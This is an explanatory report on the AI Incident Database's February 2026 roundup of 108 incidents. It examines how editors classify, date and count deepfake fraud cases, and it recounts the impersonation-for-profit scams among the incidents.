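# How the AI Incident Database measured deepfake fraud in its February 2026 analysis

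## What did the AI Incident Database publish in February 2026?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public online archive of harms and near harms in which AI allegedly played a part. Its entries include an autonomous car that killed a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that set off a market crash and a facial recognition system that led police to arrest an innocent person. The database follows the example of civil aviation, where a shared archive of past accidents has done much to improve safety, according to the database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*. Collection of reports began in 2018, according to the Digital Safety Research Institute's *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents*, and the site opened to the public in November 2020. By mid-November 2026, incident numbers had passed 1,800.

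Many of the recent entries concern deepfakes, which are video, audio or images made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Fraudsters use them to impersonate people their victims trust. On 2 February 2026 the database's lead editor, Daniel Atherton, published a review of 108 new entries on its blog. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) put deepfake fraud first among five themes and called it "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian reported the analysis under a headline about fraud on an "industrial scale".

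### Who runs the database

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a small American non-profit, maintains and develops the database. Its executive director is Sean McGregor, a machine learning safety researcher who launched the AIID. Its board has three voting members: Patrick Hall of George Washington University, Heather Frase of the testing firm Veraitech and Kristian Hammond of Northwestern University. The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the UL Research Institutes, provides substantial support, including several of the engineers. Outsiders can submit material, but the AI Incident Database's *About* page lists only two incident editors, McGregor and Atherton, who decide what happens to submissions.

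Atherton holds a doctorate in English, teaches in the English department at Georgetown University, and co-wrote a glossary of AI terms with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to his biography, he is interested in how genre and narrative frame a subject. The contributors' leaderboard credits him with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from anonymous submitters and 93 from Khoa Lam, a former data editor. He therefore gathered much of the material in which he saw the pattern he described in February. This makes it hard to separate his search habits from his reading of the results, though it is no reason to distrust his description.

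### Reports, incident IDs and roundups

A *report* is one published account, usually a news article, that an editor attaches to an incident. An *incident ID* is the number of the record for one event or one traceable campaign, however many reports describe it and however many people it harmed. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) set out this distinction at length in October 2026, eight months after the roundup, but the earlier edition of the guide already contained the rule.

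Incidents in the February batch vary widely in scale. Incident 1256 concerns purported deepfake investment adverts through which 5,000 investors lost 500 million Swedish kronor. Incident 1339 concerns a purportedly cloned voice allegedly used to take 97,500 rupees, a little over $1,000, from the owner of a play school in Indore, India. Each has one ID, so the number of IDs doesn't measure the number of victims, videos or crimes.

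The editors deliberately and often use words such as "purported", "reportedly" and "allegedly" in the titles of these records. They record what public sources allege and do not rule on whether each allegation is true, or even whether a given video was AI-generated.

A *roundup* is a blog post in which an editor goes through the latest IDs and comments on trends. The series began as a monthly newsletter in 2022 and had slowed to one post every three months by late 2025. These posts are looser than the word "analysis" suggests. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* of November 2025 alternates summaries of incidents with reflections that draw on Roland Barthes, Jacques Ellul and other critics, and he describes the post as partly a place to work through the database's own methods. The February roundup is much shorter and leaves out the literary theory, but it is still an editor's essay on a batch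 of records, followed by a list of those records.

### The 108 incidents and their five themes

The batch runs from Incident 1254 to Incident 1361 and consists of records that editors created between the beginning of November 2025 and the end of January 2026. Some of the events are much older. Incident 1336, about deepfake videos of an Indian politician in the Delhi election campaign, is dated February 2020. Incident 1276, about a couple in Ottawa who reportedly lost CA$177,023 to a fake Elon Musk investment scheme, is dated October 2023. Atherton says near the top of the post that some of the incidents happened a while back.

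He then sorts the batch into five themes and cites incidents by ID. The table lists the themes in his order, with the number of different IDs he cites under each.

| Theme | Examples Atherton gives | IDs cited |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake-enabled fraud | Investment adverts with faked endorsements; fake doctors promoting wellness products | 19 |
| Synthetic sexual imagery | Fake nude images of school pupils; sexualised images that the chatbot Grok posted on X | 10 |
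| Failures of official institutions | An Argentine judge's alleged undisclosed use of ChatGPT; a false earthquake alert | 8 |
| Wrong or dangerous chatbot answers | Alleged encouragement of self-harm; incorrect financial guidance in the UK | 6 |
| Autonomous vehicles and sensors | Alleged collisions involving Waymo's driverless cars; false gun alerts in schools | 7 |

These citations add up to 50 of the 108 IDs. The other 58 appear only in the list at the foot of the post, and some of them clearly belong under one of the five headings. Incident 1285, for example, is a romance scam in which a purported deepfake of the actor Jason Momoa reportedly cost a British widow $600,000, but Atherton does not cite it in the fraud section. Other records fit none of the themes well, such as Incident 1263, in which a Chinese state-linked group reportedly used Anthropic's Claude Code for cyber espionage.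 The 19 fraud citations are therefore only examples, and anyone who wants to count the fraud incidents has to go through the full list.

### How the scam works, in Atherton's account

Atherton calls fraud the "largest, most repetitive thread" in the batch. The repetition is the part he explains best. Again and again he finds the same scheme, which runs as follows:

1. A public figure, usually a politician, media personality, celebrity or business leader, appears to endorse a product or an investment platform. The endorsement is fake.
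2. The fraudsters spread the video or advert through social networks with a large reach.
3. People who respond enter what marketers call a funnel, a series of steps that narrows towards a purchase. Here the last step is a transfer of money to the fraudsters.

The people whom fraudsters impersonated varied by country. They used news presenters and business figures in Thailand, the finance minister in Greece, the state premier in Western Australia, and members of the government in Guernsey, Malta and Cyprus. Elon Musk was impersonated in more than one country, and Atherton cites five separate records that involve his likeness. A related group of cases relied on medical authority. In one, a purported deepfake advert, a physician seemed to recommend a cream for lipedema, a disorder of fat tissue. In another, invented influencers promoted wellness products on TikTok.

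According to Atherton, this works because the fake only has to be plausible from when a person notices the video until they act on it. He made a similar point in November 2025, when he wrote that people recognise a face at once but need time to verify a claim. If he is right, making deepfakes more realistic helps fraudsters less than one might expect, because a mediocre fake will do if enough people see it. The records he cites are consistent with this, since they describe ordinary adverts on Facebook and YouTube far more often than elaborate live impersonations.

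### What "industrial" means in the post

Based on this pattern, Atherton suggests that people should stop treating deepfakes only as a problem of false content and see them as the front end of an "industrial fraud stack". In software, a stack is a set of layered components that work together. The deepfake is the component that the victim sees. Behind it are the big platforms' advertising systems, which automatically find suitable viewers, and behind those are the arrangements for collecting money. Videos cost little to produce, and the fraudsters can adjust them according to which versions draw clicks and messages. They can then repeat the impersonation at will, with a new face each time.

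That argument is about how the fraud is put together. It depends on whether the scams run on the same components rather than on how many there are, so it could fail even for an enormous number of scams if thousands of unconnected people were each improvising. The post also gives less evidence for some components than for others. Atherton cites a series of records for the fake endorsements but only one for the advertising systems, Incident 1268, which concerns reports that Meta's automated advertising and targeting tools enabled large-scale fraud revenue. He cites none for the claim that fraudsters revise their videos in response to clicks.

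At the end of the post, Atherton offers a second phrase, "industrialized plausibility", as a better description of the dominant threat than "superintelligence". He breaks it down into cheap realism, plus distribution, plus weak verification. He is summing up the whole batch, including fake news images and mistaken official alerts, so the phrase is not a finding about fraud alone.

Neither phrase describes how much fraud there is. The words "industrial scale" come from the Guardian's headline and do not appear in the post. The change from an industrial *method* to an industrial *scale* matters because scale is a quantity, and Atherton did not publish one.

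### What the post leaves out

Atherton doesn't say how many of the 108 incidents, or what percentage, were impersonation for profit, his name for scams that use a trusted identity to get money. He also doesn't add up the losses. Some titles in the list include the loss from a single case, from the play school owner's 97,500 rupees to the 500 million kronor in Sweden. Most of the fraud titles don't include a loss, and the Swedish case would make up almost all of the total for those that do.

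The category's boundaries are unclear. The section heading refers to "deepfake-enabled fraud", but the sentence that calls the theme the largest refers to impersonation for profit, which overlaps with deepfake fraud but is not the same thing. Incident 1275, for example, is a purportedly AI-enhanced phishing campaign whose operators posed as Australian government services. It is impersonation for profit, but nothing in its title indicates a deepfake, so whether it counts towards the largest theme depends on which label is used.

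Atherton did publish a count three months later, in the *AI Incident Roundup* of May 2026. Of the next 109 incident IDs, he assigned 22, about a fifth, to synthetic-media scams and consumer fraud, and listed each one. This was again the largest group, which makes the February ranking more believable. But the count covers a different batch of incidents under a differently worded category, so it can't be applied to the February post.

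The missing comparison with earlier periods is more serious. Atherton writes that the prominence of these scams is "in keeping with previous roundups", and his earlier posts broadly support this. In his *AI Incident Roundup* of August 2025, he already described identity manipulation as "a central vector" of AI-aided fraud. In November he remarked on how ordinary deepfake-enabled fraud had become, although he revised that page in March 2026, after the February post had drawn attention. But the earlier posts don't give a usable number. The November list of deepfake incidents, for instance, has 38 IDs, but it mixes investment scams with political fakes and hoax videos of tigers in India and Bangladesh.

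The phrase "in keeping with" also suggests continuity. The suggestion of growth comes from single words: deepfake fraud is "now" a default business model, and deepfakes are "increasingly" part of a larger apparatus. The one section heading that describes something as "expanding" in scale is about synthetic sexual imagery. The word "default" implies a comparison that the database cannot supply, because showing that deepfakes are the default way to run a scam would require comparing them with scams that involve no AI, which the editors do not collect.

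In his last paragraph, Atherton cautions that the batch is a snapshot and that the database relies on public accounts of highly visible incidents. This describes the material fairly, but a reader who began with the heading about a default business model could easily have stopped before reaching it.

### Three claims to test

The post and its reception raise three claims, and Atherton commits to them to different degrees. He states outright that impersonation for profit is the largest theme among the 108 incidents. The full list is public, so a reader with a clear definition can check this by counting. He also argues, from the similarities between the scams and the systems they pass through, that the fraud is organised industrially. Counting cannot settle this, so a reader would have to check the individual records for evidence of who ran the scams and what tools they shared. He barely makes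 the third claim, that deepfake fraud is growing. Testing it requires figures from more than one period, gathered the same way each time, and the February roundup doesn't provide them for any period.

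## How does the database collect and classify incidents?

Before an incident gets an ID, an editor has to decide whether the event qualifies, whether the database already covers it, when it happened and whom to name. The meaning of a count of IDs therefore depends on the rules for these decisions, which are in the Editor's Guide. Atherton and McGregor added to the guide in October 2026. Many of the additions describe what editors were already doing, but some are new, so the guide is only an approximate record of the rules Atherton followed when he created the February batch.

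### From news story to database

According to the AI Incident Database's page on its history, the collectors found the first entries through a series of Google searches. They opened the promising results on the first three pages and kept those with good information about an event. They left out results that were hypothetical or academic, or that involved no real harm.

Anyone can now submit a source. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) counted 96 named submitters and more than 3,300 reports from 1,200 web domains. The database's Media Landscape chart sizes each domain by the number of reports it has supplied, according to the site's *Apps and Summaries* page.

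Submitters fill in a form with the source's web address, title, authors, publication date and full text. They also propose an incident date and mark the source as evidence of an incident or of an issue, the database's term for a risk that has not yet led to a known harm. If the database already covers the event, they enter the existing ID. Otherwise they leave that field empty, which proposes a new ID. The submission then waits in a queue for an editor.

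The editor first checks for duplicates by searching the incident list for names, places, alternative spellings and distinctive phrases. The editor normally files an article from a second outlet, a later lawsuit or a regulator's response under the existing incident ID. The database has followed this rule since the beginning. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, gave the example of Incident 3, which then combined 18 reports on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliner. He expected that matching new reports to old incidents would require better tools as the collection grew. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a retrieval program that finds likely matches for an editor to consider. Each missed match inflates any count of incidents because it gives the same event another ID.

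Atherton, Lam and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Editor's Story* that incident editors work together to decide whether an event qualifies. But the pages for Incidents 1256 and 1339, the Swedish and Indian frauds, each list Atherton as the only editor.

### What counts as an incident

The working definition of an incident is an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Paeth and colleagues gave the same wording in 2024, so it almost certainly applied to the February batch. To apply it, an editor asks five questions:

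1. Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did the system help cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near harm?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

For the third question, the guide offers a "but-for" test, in which the editor asks whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The system doesn't have to be the main cause or to malfunction, so a deepfake tool that works perfectly still qualifies when a fraudster uses it to cause harm.

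Financial loss counts as harm, but a scam can qualify as an incident before anyone pays. Atherton and McGregor say an incident can begin when fraudsters use the deceptive material against a target. They also count near harms, such as when a bank employee stops a victim of voice cloning from transferring money. This helps explain why so many of the fraud titles in the February list give no loss. Incident 1271, on the purported deepfake of the Greek finance minister, qualifies as long as a scam used his likeness.

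A general warning about deepfake scams does not qualify as an incident. By 2022 the review queue had filled with reports that described risks but no event, so *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced a separate category for them, the *issue*. One of its examples was an article about the new risks that deepfakes pose for internet relationships, which was not an incident because it lacked a specific case. Editors treat studies the same way if they report a pattern without identifiable events, so a survey that found a million deepfake scams would not increase the incident count.

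Paeth and colleagues planned to align the term "issue" with "hazard", which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses for potential harms. The October 2026 guide still uses "issue".

### Evidence of AI when nobody knows the tool

In a deepfake scam, the *deployer* is normally the fraudster and the *developer* is whoever built the software. Fraudsters have no reason to reveal either. TIME magazine reported in January 2026 that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer.

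An editor can create an incident without knowing which tool was used, provided that a source establishes that someone used AI. Atherton and McGregor accept a named system, an explicit admission, a technical description or a "credible attribution". They tell editors to check that the source identifies the material as AI-generated rather than reporting a suspicion. They also warn against relying on detection software alone, and against guessing the developer from the look of a video or the popularity of a product. They do not require a forensic examination, so a statement by a police officer or a journalist can be enough.

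Incident 1339 is based on this kind of evidence. On the evening of 6 January 2026, the owner of a play school in Indore answered a call from a number that closely resembled her cousin's. According to The New Indian Express' *Madhya Pradesh’s first AI voice-cloning fraud reported in Indore* (2026), the caller sounded exactly like the cousin and said that a friend needed urgent heart surgery. He claimed to be sending money to her payment account in instalments and asked her to forward it to a hospital doctor through QR codes. No money had arrived, but message alerts seemed to confirm the deposits, so her teenage daughter made four transfers totalling 97,500 rupees.

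The claim that the caller used AI rests on how the caller sounded. A senior police officer told NDTV, in *Scamsters Use AI To Clone Cousin's Voice*, that the voice was exactly like the cousin's and that this "strongly indicates" AI voice modulation. The victim had last spoken to her cousin about two years earlier, and the call lasted five minutes. Neither outlet mentions a recording, a technical analysis or a particular tool. The officer may be right, but a good mimic could have sounded the same.

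An editor also can't easily tell how much the voice contributed. The caller had a lookalike number and fake deposit alerts, and one QR code carried the name of a doctor who works at the hospital. The cloned voice, if there was one, probably made the rest believable. To apply the but-for test, though, an editor has to imagine the same scam without the voice, and a newspaper article gives little basis for that.

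The New Indian Express reported that police believed the case was the state's first of its kind. But The420.in's *AI Voice-Cloning Fraud Strikes MP for First Time* (2026), which Atherton attached to the same ID, called it the first "confirmed" one. He used the more cautious version in his title, which includes both "purportedly" and "allegedly".

The tags on this record have also changed. An earlier version of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1339* attributed the technology to "Unknown voice cloning technology developers" and its use to "Unknown scammers". A later version, also published in Japanese, lists the developers as "Deepfake technology developers" and "Synthetic audio generation technology developers", and the deployers as "Scammers". The new labels still identify nobody, because they follow a policy, now part of the guide, of replacing "unknown" tags with the general role a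 person or company played. If editors make the same change across older records, a search for "unknown" will find fewer cases than it would have in January 2026, even though nobody has learned who built the tools.

### One ID for one victim or for 5,000

The AI Incident Database counts each record once, regardless of the size of the loss. The reported Swedish loss in *Incident 1256*, about $52.5 million in 2025, is nearly 50,000 times the loss in Indore. It averages about 100,000 kronor for each of the 5,000 investors.

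According to the Swedish record, fraudsters used fabricated videos and profiles of well-known finance figures, including the journalist Gabriel Mellqvist and the investor Günter Mårder, to promote shares on Meta's platforms in pump-and-dump schemes. In such a scheme, fraudsters promote shares they already own and sell them once the price rises, and the people they persuaded to buy lose money when the price falls.

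Atherton attached four reports to this ID, but they are not all independent. Two come from Sveriges Radio, the Swedish public broadcaster, and a third, Omni's *Savers are being deceived* (2025), quotes an interview that Mellqvist gave to Sveriges Radio. Omni attributes the figures for victims and losses to the Swedish Financial Supervisory Authority, which makes them more credible than a newsroom's estimate.

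It is less clear that they describe a single event. Omni gives the total for "the frauds", in the plural, and Sveriges Radio's *Thousands of small savers in Sweden conned out of millions* (2025) also refers to share scams in general. Neither outlet says that one group ran all the scams or that all 5,000 investors had seen a deepfake, although both describe AI fakes as the fraudsters' method. However, the incident's title attributes the entire loss to "purportedly AI-generated deepfake investment ads".

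Atherton and McGregor's rule for campaigns allows one ID for a coordinated operation if the source presents it as bounded, with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. They usually prefer separate IDs when sources independently document different victims, dates, countries or methods. The Swedish case has a country, a year, a platform and named victims of impersonation, but no known group of perpetrators. It looks more like a national total for one kind of fraud than one operation. A strict editor might have filed the total as an issue and given separate IDs to the impersonations of Mellqvist and Mårder. A single record is also defensible, since the sources don't link individual investors' losses to particular fakes.

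Under the October 2026 guide, editors can also give a campaign and an episode within it separate IDs if the episode has its own date, victim or consequence that would be useful to find separately. One article can support both records. Editors are not supposed to create an ID for every post or transaction, but the number of IDs for a single operation still depends partly on how much detail journalists provide.

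### Why repeated scams get separate IDs

AI systems often repeat the same mistake. Paeth and colleagues call this "multiplicity" and point out that even a small error rate in a popular chatbot can affect thousands of people. To deal with it, McGregor and colleagues introduced the *variant* in 2022. A variant is a separate event that involves the same AI system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. Editors can list it under the original incident's ID even if it has no published report of its own.

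Deepfake scams rarely fit this definition, even when they look alike, because an editor who doesn't know which tools the fraudsters used cannot establish that two scams involved the same one. Atherton and McGregor advise editors in that position to link the records as related incidents, so each keeps its own ID. For example, another Indore resident reportedly lost 183,000 rupees to callers who imitated his brother-in-law in Sydney. The database recorded his case as *Incident 1566*, not as a variant of Incident 1339.

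Ten similar failures of one named chatbot can share an ID, while ten similar scams with unidentified tools will usually get ten IDs. To the extent that editors use variants as intended, a count of IDs therefore gives deepfake fraud more weight than equally frequent chatbot errors. But the campaign rule can have the opposite effect, as in Sweden, where thousands of losses share one ID, so no single correction would convert a count of IDs into a count of crimes.

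### Incident dates and creation dates

The *incident date* is supposed to be the day the harmful event happened. For an ongoing episode, an editor uses the date of the first known harm or earliest identifiable event in the series. If that date is unknown, the editor falls back on the date of a lawsuit, complaint or investigation, then on the first public report of the harm, and finally on the publication date of the source that established the record.

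In 2020 McGregor listed the incident date among the "objective facts" the database would hold about each report. Four years later, "Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database", which he co-wrote, listed ambiguity about time first among the editors' main difficulties. Its example was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the algorithm began to do harm, and the damage continued long after the accusations, with some of the children going into foster care.

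The two fraud records differ in the same way. Incident 1339 is dated 6 January 2026, the day of the phone call. Incident 1256 is dated 24 October 2025, which Atherton's note says is the date of the earliest Swedish-language report, by the broadcaster TV4. He adds that the fraud reportedly took place throughout 2025 and that he may revise the date. A chart by incident date would therefore show a year's losses on a single day.

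An incident appears in a roundup based on the date an editor creates its ID, which is separate from the date of the incident. Atherton's list gives an incident date for 107 of the 108 incidents in the February batch. Of these, 45 happened before the roundup's three-month period began in November 2025, including 12 from before 2025. More than two-fifths of the batch are therefore older events that editors added during those months, which complicates any claim about a trend.

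The database's Reporting Lag chart covers only part of this delay. It measures the time from the incident date to the first published report, according to the database's description, so it leaves out the time from that report to the creation of the ID. Where an editor has used the date of the first report as the incident date, as in the Swedish case, the lag is zero no matter how long the fraud had been running.

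### What the titles say about the evidence

Incidents originally had no titles. McGregor explained in 2020 that descriptions change as people learn more, and that the companies and non-profits then involved would struggle to agree on the wording. The editors now write a short past-tense title and a description of about 500 characters for each incident.

Under the guide, the wording of a title depends on the strength of the evidence. For an allegation or a pending lawsuit, an editor uses a hedge such as "allegedly". An editor can state directly what a company has admitted or what a court or regulator has formally found. When people dispute whether a video is AI-generated, the title should attribute the judgement, for instance by saying the video was "reportedly identified" as AI-generated.

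In the February list, 107 of the 108 titles contain a hedge such as "reportedly". The exception is Incident 1336, on the Indian politician's deepfake videos in 2020. Even the shuttle bus in Incident 1347 "was reportedly rear-ended", although this happened during a demonstration ride for the US Department of Transportation. Because the hedges are almost universal, readers can't use them to tell a well-documented deepfake from a police officer's inference, and have to open the reports instead.

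### Three taxonomies and their coverage

In 2020 McGregor wanted the database's staff to avoid "top-down analysis or narrative" and let outside groups add their own classifications. Atherton's roundups depart from that plan. His five themes are an editorial grouping chosen to describe one batch of incidents, whereas a *taxonomy* is a fixed set of categories that people or software apply to every incident by the same rules. Three taxonomies are prominent on the site.

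The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University designed a taxonomy of harm. Human annotators record whether an incident involved tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, or intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. They also record whether an AI system was involved and whether they can clearly link it to the outcome. The AI Incident Database's instructions allow them to answer "maybe" to the question about involvement. Paeth and colleagues found that clearer definitions reduced disagreement between annotators but did not eliminate it.

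The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers the technical causes of incidents. Annotators record what a system was for, how it worked and why it failed, and mark each answer as known or only potential. This is useful for incidents such as a car misreading a stop sign, but Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that it suits deepfake fraud poorly, because malicious use can cause harm without any technical failure.

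The third taxonomy comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of AI risks that researchers have described. It sorts incidents into seven domains and 23 subdomains, and also by whether the main cause was a human or an AI, whether the harm was intentional, and whether the harm came before or after the system's release. According to the repository's incident tracker, a language model, rather than a person, classifies each incident from the database's raw reports.

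| Taxonomy | Applied by | Incidents covered | Nearest category to impersonation for profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Human annotators | 214 of more than 750 (2024) | Financial loss |
| GMF | Human annotators | 188 of more than 750 (2024) | None; it classifies technical failures |
| MIT | A language model | 988 (mid-2026) | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |

The figures for CSET and GMF come from Paeth and colleagues, and each covers between a quarter and three-tenths of the database at the time. CSET's designers meant their work to show what annotation could do, not to cover everything. Incident numbers have more than doubled since then, and neither taxonomy appears on the pages for Incidents 1256 and 1339. The MIT figure is the sum of the categories on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page. There were at least 1,470 incident numbers by mid-2026, so the figure covers at most about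 two-thirds of them. A draft policy on the database's test site gives preference to taxonomies that already cover the applicable incidents, which favours automatic classification.

None of the three taxonomies has a category equivalent to impersonation for profit. In the CSET taxonomy, financial loss is a type of harm that applies equally to a faulty trading algorithm. MIT's subdomain 4.3, "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", is closer because its definition includes impersonating a trusted person for illegitimate financial benefit as one example among several. The same definition also covers plagiarism, blackmail and humiliating or sexual imagery, so the subdomain combines material that Atherton put under separate themes. The subdomain's 193 incidents are therefore an upper limit on the number of impersonation scams that the model placed there. The subdomain also does not distinguish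 frauds by size, and the Swedish and Indian frauds have identical classifications in every MIT field.

The tags that editors add by hand, which are separate from the taxonomies, come closest to identifying deepfake fraud. Both frauds now have "Scammers" as a deployer and "Deepfake technology" as an implicated system. A search for that pair would exclude most plagiarism and sexual imagery, but it would miss scams that an editor tagged differently. Atherton and McGregor also warn that totals based on tags can change when editors merge or rename tags, even if no new incident has occurred.

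## How many of the 108 incidents were impersonation for profit?

About 24 of the 108 incidents, or 22%, were scams in which fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate a real person or institution. Atherton published no total, so this figure comes from a count of his list. Other reasonable definitions give between 18 and 28, and fraud is the largest of his five themes under every definition. However, only half of the scams he cites are dated within the three months the post covers.

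### The rule for the recount

Atherton's typical case is an investment scam that draws on "familiar faces and trusted formats", but he also includes fake cures and a false romance. The recount therefore needs its own boundary, and includes an incident if it meets three conditions:

1. The fraudsters posed as a real person or institution that their targets had some reason to trust.
2. They did this to get money from the people they deceived, whether as an investment, a purchase, a gift or a donation.
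3. The record alleges that they used AI to create the false identity.

An incident can count as impersonation for profit even if nobody paid. In Incident 1288, fraudsters allegedly used a deepfake video, fabricated images and fake local news articles to show Guernsey's chief minister, Lindsay de Sausmarez, endorsing a nonexistent investment scheme. The summary on the AI Incident Database's *Unknown generative AI tools* page mentions a police warning but no victim, yet Atherton cites the case as fraud.

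The third condition takes the allegation of AI at face value, as the editors do. In *Incident 1328*, for example, an 80-year-old American woman reportedly believed she was in a relationship with Elon Musk and bought more than $50,000 in Apple gift cards for the fraudsters. The only report attached to the incident is a personal finance article based on a Reddit user's account of their mother. The AI Incident Database's copy of the article says only that a criminal "may have created videos or recordings of Musk". If the recount required proof of AI, this case and others would probably drop out.

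### The 18 scams that Atherton cites

Atherton's fraud section lists 19 incident IDs. The recount leaves out one, Incident 1268 on Meta's advertising systems, because it is evidence about how the scams spread and not itself an impersonation. The other 18 make up 16.7% of the 108 incidents.

Thirteen of the 18 involve investments or cryptocurrency, three involve health products, and one is the false romance with Musk. The last is Incident 1306, in which a Florida couple lost $45,000 to someone impersonating him; its title gives no other details. The 18 are therefore fairly uniform, which supports Atherton's description of the thread as repetitive.

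Scams that impersonate doctors don't always sell medical products. Atherton groups *Incident 1314* (2025) with fake medical endorsements, but the scam was an investment. An 82-year-old woman in Florida reportedly lost about $200,000 after she watched a purported deepfake of a doctor she trusted from the autism community. She believed the investment would secure her autistic grandson's future. By contrast, the victim in Incident 1341 bought a cream for about $300 after seeing a Facebook advert that appeared to show her own physician recommending it, according to the AI Incident Database's *David Amron* page.

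One of the 18 fails the first condition because it didn't impersonate a real person. In Incident 1359, the operators of several TikTok accounts reportedly invented people to promote their wellness products and made up their personal testimonials. The operators made false claims about fertility and hair growth, and reused some of the characters on different accounts with inconsistent life stories, according to the AI Incident Database's *Unknown TikTok account operators* page. The personal testimonial may still be one of Atherton's "trusted formats". Without this case, his examples include 17 impersonations of real people.

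### Ten more candidates

Ten of the 58 incidents that Atherton leaves out of his themes have titles that suggest impersonation for profit. The table shows whether each one meets the rule, based on its fuller record.

| Incident | False identity | What the fraudsters sought | Meets the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1285 | The actor Jason Momoa | Money from a supposed partner | Yes |
| 1287 | A Scottish woman raising money for her father | Donations | Yes |
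| 1338 | A Montenegrin politician and surgeon, among others | Sales of health products and investments | Yes |
| 1339 | The victim's cousin | Money for supposed heart surgery | Yes |
| 1355 | Pastors and other church leaders | Donations | Yes |
| 1275 | Australian government services | Login details | Yes, without a deepfake |
| 1280 | Technical support, bank staff and officials | Transfers from savings | Yes, but AI use is unconfirmed |
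| 1291 | Invented women | Money and forced labour | No |
| 1327 | An invented female trader | Bitcoin | No |
| 1319 | Not known | Payments into a supposed investment | Unclear |

*Incident 1338* (2026) closely matches Atherton's standard scheme. Purported deepfakes of Vladimir Dobričanin, a well-known surgeon and member of parliament in Montenegro, appeared in Facebook and Instagram adverts that led to scam websites. Dobričanin found out when an elderly woman asked him where she could buy the eye drops he seemed to endorse.

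*Incident 1285*, the Momoa impersonation, also belongs in the count. The victim, a British widow, reportedly sold her home after coming to believe the relationship was genuine. Being a romance scam is no reason to exclude it, since Atherton cites the very similar Musk case under fraud.

The person impersonated does not have to be a celebrity. The caller in Indore posed as the victim's cousin, who works for the police in Uttar Pradesh, according to the AI Incident Database. In *Incident 1287*, fraudsters copied the Facebook profile of a Glasgow woman who was raising money for her father, then in a coma in Turkey, and asked for donations themselves. Her family had to pause the real appeal. The evidence of AI is thin because the fraudsters reused her own photos and posts, which requires no AI. *Incident 1287* describes the rest only as "purportedly AI-generated or deepfake-style content".

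In *Incident 1355*, impersonators reportedly used cloned voices and fake videos of pastors, including the Catholic podcaster Father Mike Schmitz, to ask for donations and spread inflammatory sermons. The requests for donations are enough to meet the rule, although the record does not show how much of the material included them.

### Scams that borrow an institution's name

The two institutional cases are weaker examples of impersonation for profit. In *Incident 1275*, attackers reportedly sent more than 270,000 emails in 2025 that appeared to come from Services Australia and its welfare programme, Centrelink. Analysts at the security company Mimecast reportedly said that the attackers used AI to write convincing messages and avoid detection. The emails contained no fake face or voice, and the immediate aim was to steal login details. The case fits the category if the attackers wanted the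 logins for financial gain, which seems likely.

*Incident 1280* (2025) concerns the "Phantom Hacker" scam, in which fraudsters persuade mostly older people that their accounts are in danger. The fraudsters pose as technical support workers, bank staff and government officials over three phases, then get victims to move their money to an account the fraudsters control. Newer versions allegedly use cloned voices, but Atherton notes that earlier FBI warnings about the scam do not confirm this.

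He also calls the record a "cluster ID" for reports of Phantom Hacker scams that allegedly involve AI, so it covers an unknown number of separate frauds. It meets the rule for this recount, but it is the least certain of the seven additions.

### Invented people and unidentified faces

Two of the remaining three cases used invented people. In *Incident 1327*, a recently divorced man lost his retirement savings of one bitcoin to a fraudster posing as an attractive female trader. TradingView's *How an AI-fueled romance scam drained a Bitcoin retirement fund* (2025) describes the trader's portraits as "entirely synthetic". The fraudster reportedly placed a fabricated face over their own in real time on video calls, and the victim bought a plane ticket to meet her.

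*Incident 1291* (2025) concerns three South Korean men accused of posing as women online. VnExpress' *South Korean fugitives who tricked men with deepfake romance scam arrested* also describes the women as personas the suspects created. According to Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam arrests three Republic of Korea men* (2025), the men offered their victims paid trips, lured them into Cambodia, took their passports and forced them to memorise scripts for other scams. Authorities estimate that the network took about $1 million between August and December 2024. The record concerns human trafficking at least as much as fraud.

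The rule leaves out cases where a fraudster invents a lover. Atherton's explanation of why the scams work depends on trust that already exists, but a fraudster who invents a lover has to build trust through conversation. The method of persuasion is different, even if the technology is the same. One argument for including these cases is that Atherton counts the invented TikTok influencers.

*Incident 1319* is harder to classify. A married couple in Samsun, Turkey, clicked on a Facebook advert and believed an investment video allegedly made with AI. According to Yeni Akit's *Artificial intelligence defrauded people of 1.5 million Turkish Lira!* (2025), the only report attached to the record, the fraudsters began with small payments, then demanded money for file fees, insurance and tax. They had the couple share their screens and take out loans, and the couple also sold their gold and borrowed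 from relatives. The article does not say who appeared in the video. It may well have been a public figure, as in most of the adverts Atherton cites, or it could have been an invented presenter.

### Impersonation without an obvious scam

Three other titles describe impersonation but don't mention an attempt to take money from the audience. In Incident 1321, the Indian actress Shilpa Shetty complained to the Mumbai High Court about AI-enabled impersonation and misuse of her likeness. Incident 1331 concerns purported deepfakes of Yanis Varoufakis, the former Greek finance minister, on YouTube and social media. In Incident 1346, purportedly AI-generated videos showed the American columnist George Will commenting on Donald Trump and the Supreme Court.

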